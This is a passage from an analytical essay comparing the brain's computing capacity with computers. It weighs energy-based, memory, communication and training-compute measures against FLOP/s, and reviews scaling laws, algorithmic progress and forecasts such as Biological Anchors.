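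The simulation covered 10 million neurons. The computer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan multiplied the power by 10,000 to cover a human brain and got 2.7 gigawatts. They then said that a brain, at 12 watts, was 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient, although 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only 2.25 × 10⁸. Because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, they multiplied again by 30,000 and got 2.7 × 10¹³. This ratio goes into what they call the Erasi equation:

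power of a superintelligence = power of one brain × relative efficiency of the brain × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

To outdo one person by a factor of three, the machine would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outdo eight billion people by the same factor, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. Correcting the arithmetic divides both figures by four, but they are still impossibly large.

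The choice of benchmark matters far more. If the computer ran at the stated 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for eight hours, it used about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. That is more than 200 times what the seven-layer network uses and more than three million times what a basic Hodgkin–Huxley neuron uses. The power estimate is so large mainly because simulating biological detail takes so much computation.

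Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they argue that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They give no evidence that the simulation measures that amount. The same method fails for computer chips, as the V100 example showed. Carlsmith also cites a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, which took about a million clock cycles on a modern processor for each cycle of the original chip. Yet programs that reproduce only the chip's instructions easily run its software at full speed.

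Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) return to the BioFlop in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. They think researchers may not know exactly how efficient the brain is until they have this unit, but concede that the brain's analogue signals may make it hard to define. They also repeat the conclusion that mimicking a brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces, using the Blue Brain simulation as the benchmark.

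They don't define the BioFlop either. A definition would have to specify which event to count and how precise that event is. The obvious event to count is the synaptic operation, but the conversion to FLOP would then be as uncertain as before. Their practical suggestions, such as chips that compute only when a signal arrives, don't depend on the BioFlop.

### Cannell's efficiency argument

Cannell argues from the brain's energy use that it can't be doing much more computation than one would estimate from its synapse count. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he claims the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits for its kind of computing.

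Cannell's argument starts from the noise in a neuron's analogue signals. Each ion carrying a signal may or may not cross the membrane, so a precise signal needs many ions. He calculates that a multiplication precise to 8 bits needs about 100,000 ions and about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He adds a similar amount for sending signals along the brain's wiring, and compares the total with the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

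On these figures, 10 watts could power at most 10¹⁶ such operations a second. Less precise operations would raise this limit. If each bit of precision removed cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, as in the analogue circuits described earlier, a 5-bit operation takes 1/64 as much energy as an 8-bit one, and the limit rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷ a second. Cannell accepts that most synapses have well below 8 bits of precision, but he expects the few precise ones to use most of the energy.

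*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that his limits come from engineering rather than thermodynamics. Multiplication doesn't have to use analogue signals, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle use about 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

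That concession weakens his predictions about future computers more than his claim about the brain, because the brain does seem to be irreversible. But comparing that claim with two other estimates shows that it also depends on what he counts as useful work.

| Estimate | What counts as useful work | Energy used ÷ minimum energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | multiplications of up to 8 bits at synapses, plus wiring | about 10 |
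| Levy and Calvert | the computation each neuron does on its inputs | about 10⁸ |
| Sandberg | one bit per spike | about 10¹¹ |

The brain's power consumption alone is not enough to calculate how much useful work it does or how efficiently it does it. Calculating either one also requires knowing the other.

### Energy per operation

People often compare brains and computers by joules per FLOP. In 2022 a LessWrong user called Jesse compared the brain with the supercomputer Fugaku, which delivers about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, or 7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP. Engineers can measure Fugaku's FLOP/s and power use, but for the brain they can measure only power use.

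If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it would be about 3,000 times more energy-efficient than Fugaku. That figure falls to about 30 at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and rises to more than 300,000 at the top. Sandberg warned that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

Jesse also included the energy lost in producing food, because crops capture sunlight much less efficiently than solar panels. On that basis, people and computers came out about even. One commenter called this "basically cheating", and another said he wouldn't blame a processor for the inefficiency of its solar panels. Jesse replied that the source of the fuel matters to someone deciding whether to automate a job. That is true, but the cost of employing a person is a separate question from how efficiently the brain computes.

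Joules per FLOP is useful for comparing two chips at the same precision, but for a brain it can't replace an estimate of FLOP/s, because it is calculated from that estimate.

### Energy per task

Measuring energy per task avoids this problem because it doesn't require converting synaptic operations into FLOP. It also avoids comparing the power use of one brain with that of a whole data centre. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026), contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the "vast computing infrastructure" that AI can require, but that infrastructure usually serves many people at once.

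The result depends heavily on the task. Sandberg points out that a computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt computer that took 100 microseconds would use 0.01 joules.

*More than MACs* (2025) compares how much energy people and language models use per word. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. The models' figures come from public benchmarks of 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips, and assume that a word takes two tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces). The models used significantly less energy per word than people.

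Only the AI figures are measurements of energy used on the task. The human figure is the brain's total power divided by the speaking rate, so it includes energy used for seeing, hearing and regulating the body. It leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body. The brain takes about 20 percent of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), so counting the whole body would raise the figure to about 30 joules per word. The AI figures cover running the model but not training it, just as the human figure leaves out growing up and going to school. The comparison also doesn't account for differences in the quality of the words.

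The energy an AI system uses to finish a task depends partly on how many words it produces, and some systems write a great deal before they answer. Fortune (2025) reports that a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 model used 50 watt-hours to answer 1,000 prompts with its reasoning feature off and 7,626 with it on. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that a short prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o uses 0.42 watt-hours and a long one to o3, a reasoning model, uses 39. AI agents, which carry out a job in many steps, can use still more. Earth911 describes tests at KAIST, a South Korean university, in which one agent job used 348 watt-hours on average. The chips were idle for more than half of the test while they waited for web searches and other programs, but they still drew power.

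| AI task | Energy (watt-hours) | Time in which a 20-watt brain uses as much |
|---|---|---|
| R1 answer, reasoning off | 0.05 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.42 | 76 seconds |
| R1 answer, reasoning on | 7.6 | 23 minutes |
| o3, long prompt | 39 | 2 hours |
| Agent job | 348 | 17 hours |

If the agent's job would take a person a 40-hour week, their brain would use 800 watt-hours, more than twice as much as the agent. If it would take them an hour, the agent would use 17 times as much as their brain. A proper test would give people and agents the same jobs, judge the results by the same standard, and record the time and energy each used. Outsiders would struggle to do this with the leading commercial models, because the major providers have historically not disclosed energy use per query, as *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) points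 out.

Such a test would show which uses less energy, but energy per task is a poor substitute for FLOP/s as a measure of computing capacity. It can change with the hardware, even if the model does the same work. *How Hungry is AI?* found that GPT-4o mini used slightly more energy per query than the much larger GPT-4o, because it ran on older, less efficient chips.

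## Communication and memory as measures

A chip's arithmetic units are often idle because fetching a number from memory can take longer than multiplying it. A FLOP/s rating leaves out this delay, so some researchers have compared brains and computers by how fast they move information or how much they can store.

### The roofline rule

Engineers use the roofline rule to estimate how much a program is slowed by waiting for data:

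achievable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes (eight bits each) the memory can deliver each second. FLOP per byte is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches. The achievable FLOP/s rises with FLOP per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

The H100, an NVIDIA chip released in 2022, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and fetch 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025). To reach its peak FLOP/s, it has to perform about 295 FLOP on every byte it fetches.

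A language model that writes one token at a time falls far short of that. Suppose the model has 30 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 60 billion bytes. For every token, the chip fetches all the weights and uses each in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 60 billion FLOP, or one FLOP per byte, so the chip can achieve only 3.35 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 0.3 percent of its peak. The model writes at most 56 tokens a second, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle more than 16,000.

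The same chip is much busier when the model reads a prompt, because it can process many tokens together and use each weight many times after fetching it. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that writing takes roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as reading. A company can also reuse weights by batching, which means answering many users at once. With 100 users, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 100 times. But it also has to fetch each user's KV cache, the stored results from earlier in the conversation. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) identifies the weights and this cache as the main sources of memory traffic when a model writes. Users can't share their caches, so batching helps less when conversations are long.

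Newer chips don't necessarily reduce this problem. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the H100 has more bandwidth than its predecessor, the A100, but its peak FLOP/s rose by a larger factor. The H100 therefore needs to do more FLOP per byte to be fully used.

As Marblestone noted, the brain stores its memory where it does its processing, so it doesn't have to fetch a synapse's weight from elsewhere before using it. It does still have to send spikes along its axons.

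*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. Its designers say it can model complex brain structures in real time. Such a chip could do this work much faster than an Nvidia A100 without having more FLOP/s, because it spends less time waiting for data.

### Traversed edges per second

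One alternative to FLOP/s is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow the links, or edges, between points in a graph. In the test, the computer builds a large random graph, starts at one point, finds all its neighbours, then finds their neighbours, and so on. This takes very little arithmetic, but the data for the next point could be anywhere in the machine, so the score depends mainly on communication.

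Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, applied this measure to the brain for AI Impacts. Nobody can run the test on a brain, so she treated neurons as points and synapses as edges, and counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal. She took 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

- low estimate: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS
- high estimate: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

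The record at the time was 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, held by the American supercomputer Sequoia. The brain's score therefore ranged from about the same as Sequoia's to 30 times higher. Grace estimated that renting this much capacity would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. She guessed the price would fall tenfold every four years, reaching $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

Her calculation uses the synapse-counting formula without its last step, so it doesn't need the number of FLOP per synaptic operation, which nobody has measured. But it assumes that a spike crossing a synapse is similar to a computer following an edge in a graph, and that most of the communication that matters happens between neurons rather than inside them. As with FLOP/s, the comparison works in only one direction, because a brain can send spikes only along its own wiring.

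AI Impacts also converted the result into FLOP/s. In a sample of eight supercomputers, the median was 1.9 × 10⁹ TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, Grace's range would be equivalent to 0.9 × 10¹⁶ to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The group says it hasn't investigated how similar the ratios for brains and supercomputers are likely to be.

This conversion brings back the problem that TEPS had avoided. It in effect assumes 530 FLOP for every spike at every synapse, more than five times Carlsmith's upper figure. That number reflects the amount of arithmetic hardware that engineers chose to put into eight supercomputers, not any property of synapses. It also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A Rubin chip does about 1,000 times as many FLOP/s at 4 bits as at 64, but its connections to other chips are no faster. A ratio based on 4-bit arithmetic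 could therefore make the estimate for the brain hundreds of times higher.

### Carlsmith's communication method

Carlsmith describes a broader version of this idea, which he calls the communication method. It estimates how much information the brain can move over different distances, then infers from that how much the brain computes. The two should be related, because a system's computing parts sit idle when data reaches them too slowly, and moving more data helps little if they can't process it.

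Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith rough figures for communication in the brain, based on about 10 bits per spike. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second, they send 10¹² bits, or about 10¹¹ bytes, per second. Christiano used 10¹¹ bytes per second for communication with nearby neurons and 10⁹ for communication across the brain. Carlsmith compared these figures with those of the V100 chip.

| | V100 | Human brain |
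|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| Long-distance communication (bytes per second) | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Memory (bytes) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 20 |
| Computation (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | unknown |

The V100 moves 10 to 300 times as much data as the brain. The simplest argument for estimating the brain's FLOP/s from this comparison is that two machines comparable in one respect are probably comparable in others. Carlsmith's analogy is that if two cooks make equally good cheesecake crusts, the best guess is that their fillings are equally good too. Since the V100 does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, this reasoning suggests that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

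If each synapse stores about one byte, matching a brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together they could perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at least 3,000 times the estimate based on communication.

Christiano also suggested a more careful approach, which is to estimate how much a system gains from extra communication and how much from extra computation. If the brain did the equivalent of 10²⁰ FLOP/s with as little communication as the table shows, evolution could probably have produced a better brain by shifting some energy and space from computation to communication, which would be a reason to doubt such a high figure. But the best balance between communication and computation varies from task to task, and evolution faced different constraints from chip designers. The balance in computers has also changed over time, since traditional processors did less computation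 per byte moved than GPUs do.

Carlsmith hadn't checked the figures for the brain and gave the method little weight. He included it mainly to encourage others to work on it. They would need to measure the brain's communication at different distances and find out whether the trade-offs in computers also apply to brains.

### Synaptic operations per second

Designers of neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, often count synaptic operations instead of FLOP. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) compares these chips by how many synaptic events they handle per second and how much energy each event takes. Synaptic operations seem to be a natural unit for comparing a chip with a brain, because the chips have something like the brain's synapses and spikes.

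But the number of synaptic operations depends on what the designer includes. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests that about 100 researchers developed for neuromorphic computing, counts them in several ways. Suppose 1,000 inputs each connect to 100 artificial neurons, for a total of 100,000 connections. If 90 percent of the weights are zero and only 5 percent of the inputs are active, about 500 connections have both a nonzero weight and an active input. The "effective" count includes only those 500, while the "dense" count includes all 100,000, because hardware that can't skip zeros has to process every connection.

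NeuroBench also counts additions separately from multiply-adds. Processing a spike requires only additions. The two operations differ in how much data they move. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) describes a method that assumes three memory reads and one write for a multiply-add, but two reads and one write for an addition.

Even two chips that simulate the same network can have very different operation counts. A chip that updates every synapse at each time step would have a much higher count than one that updates synapses only when spikes arrive, although most of its work would be unnecessary. Vineyard, Plagge and colleagues (2021) call operations a "false idol" for this reason in *Comparing Neural Accelerators & Neuromorphic Architectures*. Conventional AI chips are designed to do as many operations as possible, whereas neuromorphic chips are designed to need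 as few as possible, so a higher count isn't always better.

NeuroBench therefore counts a program's operations but also reports how accurate its answers are, how many bytes the model occupies, how many of its weights and signals are zero, and how often it has to run. A program that processes a camera's output every 50 milliseconds, for example, has to run 20 times a second. Yik and colleagues warn that these figures don't directly show how fast or efficient the program will be on a particular chip. A separate set of tests measures the speed and energy use of complete systems on actual tasks.

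### What limits the largest brain simulations

Brain simulations are a practical test of whether FLOP/s is the right measure. If arithmetic were the main limit, the largest simulations should use most of their computers' peak FLOP/s.

Brain simulations use very little of a supercomputer's peak speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as in the 2024 simulation on 14,000 GPUs. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) and sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1.1 percent of those nodes' peak. LineShine scores 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on HPCG, a test that is closer to data-heavy scientific work than Linpack is. HPCG would therefore have predicted the simulation's speed quite well, while Linpack would have overestimated it by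 a factor of about 90.

A simulation with more detailed neurons gave a similar result. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 model of the whole mouse cortex, by Kuriyama and others, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2 percent of what Fugaku achieves on Linpack.

CerebroSim uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons, so each spike needs little arithmetic but a lot of data. The program has to look up which synapses the spike reaches, and their data is scattered across memory. It also has to send a message about the spike to every node that holds a receiving neuron. The average message is only 357 bytes, but a network link often needs packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to reach full speed. Sending these messages separately would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

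Feng and colleagues dealt with this by grouping messages going in the same direction and by sending most messages early, while the computer was still calculating other things. They could send messages early because a spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to travel along an axon. These changes made the program 59 to 262 percent faster than with standard communication software. When they simulated half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, however, each node had too little calculation to fill the time that communication took, and efficiency fell to 71 percent.

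*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons, on either GPUs or ordinary processors. This fits the view of Zanichelli and colleagues on mammal-sized brains.

Memory was also a problem for CerebroSim, whose whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit. To save space, the program can regenerate its synapses from a pseudorandom seed each time a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original. Carlsmith mentions that Izhikevich used the same method in an earlier simulation because storing all the weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes.

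This method uses less memory but more arithmetic, so a computer with little memory may perform more operations than one with plenty, even when both simulate the same brain. But it works only because the model's weights are random and never change. A brain's weights depend on what it has learned, so a program that reproduced a particular person's memories would have to store those weights.

CerebroSim's 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is within Carlsmith's range, but that doesn't confirm his estimate, because the model can't learn and Feng and colleagues tested it on patterns of resting activity rather than on tasks. A sustained rate also doesn't show how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a brain in real time. In 2013, Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.73 billion neurons, so simulating that network in real time would have required 2,400 times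 the computer's sustained speed.

### Using several numbers

A list of requirements is more useful than FLOP/s for deciding whether a computer could run a model of a brain. The table shows how many H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would meet each requirement separately. It uses the simplest model at the top of the usual estimates, with 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one spike a second, and assumes one FLOP per spike and one byte per weight.

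| Requirement | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Reading weights | 10¹⁵ bytes per second | 300 |
| Storing weights | 10¹⁵ bytes | 12,500 |

One chip would be enough if FLOP/s were the only measure. Even 12,500 chips might be too few, because the table leaves out the messages between chips and the time they take to arrive. *LIMINAL* (2025) uses a similar list to find the fastest a language model could write. Its list covers computing capacity, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips have to synchronise.

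The list answers the criticism that FLOP/s ignores most of what makes a computer fast or slow. But it doesn't rank brains and computers on a single scale, because the V100 is ahead of the brain in communication and far behind it in memory. The requirements are also specific to one program. A language model with 30 billion weights needs less than a thousandth of the storage in the table, and a different program for the brain's tasks might also need far less.

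Of these measures, memory probably comes closest to describing the brain itself. Researchers can estimate the brain's storage capacity from the number of synapses and the number of sizes they come in, without deciding how many FLOP to count for each spike. They would still have to find out how much of that capacity the brain uses, and how much of the stored information a computer would need to do the same tasks.

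## Whether more processing power means more intelligence

AI companies spend billions of dollars on computation because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so two systems that use the same amount of computation can have very different abilities.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, mostly weights. As in the last section's example, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. This gives the usual rule:

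training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls with training compute along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

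loss = floor + k × (training compute)^(−α)

The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found an exponent α of 0.093 for small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 in a well-known 2022 paper. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 19 percent of the remaining loss above the floor with the smaller exponent and 30 percent with the larger. Halving that part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the smaller exponent and 90 times as much with the larger.

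Test scores also rise with training compute, which matters because a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After allowing for release date and developer, it found that ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would therefore get 69 percent with ten times the compute and 83 percent with a hundred times.

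The best models in the data improved mainly through scale. Their training compute grew about 5,000-fold between 2022–23 and 2024–25, which alone could account for the whole rise in the top score. Compute and scores were much less closely related among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 10th percentile for efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

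All of this evidence is about the total computation used in training, whereas estimates for the brain are rates of computation. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 32 years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the resulting model would be just as capable as one trained on a faster machine in a month. Scaling laws are therefore evidence that more training makes a model more capable. They are only indirect evidence that a faster machine is more intelligent. Fast machines make large training runs practical, and larger models need more FLOP/s to run.

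### The falling cost of multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication is a good example of how the number of operations a task needs can change while the task stays the same. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns.

In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 grids of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger grids can be split repeatedly into four blocks, which saves one multiplication in eight at every level. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids therefore takes 49 multiplications instead of 64. For large n × n grids, the total grows as n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

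*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that decades of work brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024, and that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. It also reports that OpenAI published a proof on 24 November that no method can have a lower exponent. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) independently explains the October method.

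| Method | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |

The last column leaves out constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a lower exponent is slower for any grid a real computer would handle. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing. But someone who estimated in 1968 how many operations the task needs, by counting the operations computers used, could not have known that the exponent could be lower.

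OpenAI's November proof, which the company says it has formalised in the proof checker Lean, puts the lowest possible exponent at 2.25. No such proof exists for recognising a face or reviewing a paper, so nobody can rule out a much better program for those tasks.

### How fast AI algorithms improve

AI researchers call the same kind of saving algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less training compute a given level of performance takes each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about threefold a year.

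*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's later review for Epoch AI, covers the wider evidence. The main estimates of progress run from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their error ranges together stretch from about 1.1 to 300. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance of it being between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 5-fold a year with Meta's first Llama models as the reference and 4-fold with the second generation. The error range for the 4-fold estimate goes down to 1, which would mean no progress.

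The figures are so uncertain partly because there are few models to compare. One method is to measure how the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 240 million.

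He also doubts that better algorithms account for most of the progress. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Better training data could explain part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with the public text datasets available each year. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

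Using both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two savings. Patel and Han warn that their test models were tiny and that some improvements help only at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this. They started with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and removed improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed for training less than tenfold, or less than a hundredfold when they included other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. But the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the amount of training. By Ho's reading of their results, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

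Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total saving of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounted for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of text accounted for another 3.7-fold. The total would be within a factor of seven of the 22,000, but Ho notes that it requires extrapolating from small experiments over about five orders of magnitude.

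If they are right, the rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. In their analysis, the newest Transformers become 63 percent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because companies train them with more compute. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, they stay twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so this effect would inflate their figures very little. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

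The dispute matters for the case against FLOP/s because algorithms that save compute only in large training runs don't help someone with a small computer. If the savings do depend on scale, then compute and algorithms depend on each other, and neither can replace the other as a measure of progress.

### What a language model needs to run

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate for running a system, so the comparison should be with a model that has already finished training. Running one takes only the first 2 of the 6 FLOP:

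FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

For DeepSeek-V3 writing 50 tokens a second, this gives 2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 50 = 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 1/270 of 10¹⁵ and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At the pace of human conversation, about seven tokens a second, the model would need about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. A model with ten times as many active parameters, writing ten times as fast as the original 50 tokens a second, would still need only 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

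For a task such a model does as well as a person, like translating an ordinary news article, the figure is certainly enough, because the software already exists. This is a stronger result than any estimate from neurons. Carlsmith had to assume that someone would find the right software.

Even so, 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s may not be enough for everything a brain does. A person also sees, moves and keeps learning all day, while this model's parameters don't change as it works. The model also needed far more text to learn from. Someone who heard or read 200 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for twenty years would take in about a billion words, or two billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 learned from about 7,000 times as many tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people also learn from sight and touch. Still, Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much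 better at learning from limited data in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data.

The brain could be using its extra capacity for this kind of learning, as Marblestone suggested. If so, a model can need far fewer FLOP/s than a brain for the tasks it has learned and still be unable to replace the brain.

The FLOP/s of the world's chips also don't show how much AI they can run. Total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Li's 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

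### Forecasts from hardware

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ calculations per second and predicted that computers would match the brain by about 2010. The fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2002, but no AI was close to human level in 2010.

By the late 1990s Moravec had raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ and expected affordable machines of that speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil used an estimate of 10¹⁶ and expected the hardware to cost about $1,000 by around 2020. A $700 graphics card from 2020 could do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Moravec's second hardware forecast was therefore about right, while Kurzweil's was about 100 times too high.

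The arrival of capable language models in the early 2020s seems to support Moravec, but they didn't come from people programming $1,000 computers. Training GPT-3, also from 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken that graphics card more than thirty years. Both men had compared the brain with the computer that would run an AI, but the computation needed for training turned out to be the larger obstacle.

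Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred her 2020 forecast, known as *Biological Anchors*, on training compute. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her six ways of estimating the compute required. Three combine the brain's processing power with scaling laws for neural networks. Another, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP in total.

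The lifetime anchor, the easiest to check, counts the computation of one brain from birth to age 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. In the table, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is the one calculated above from its parameters and tokens. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are outside estimates quoted in the LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*.

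| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | more than 10²⁶ | more than 100 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50 |

AI companies began training models with more computation than the lifetime anchor years ago. GPT-4.5's training exceeded the anchor even at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these models could do everything a 32-year-old can. So either the brain learns more from each operation, or a newborn's brain already has a great deal built in by evolution.

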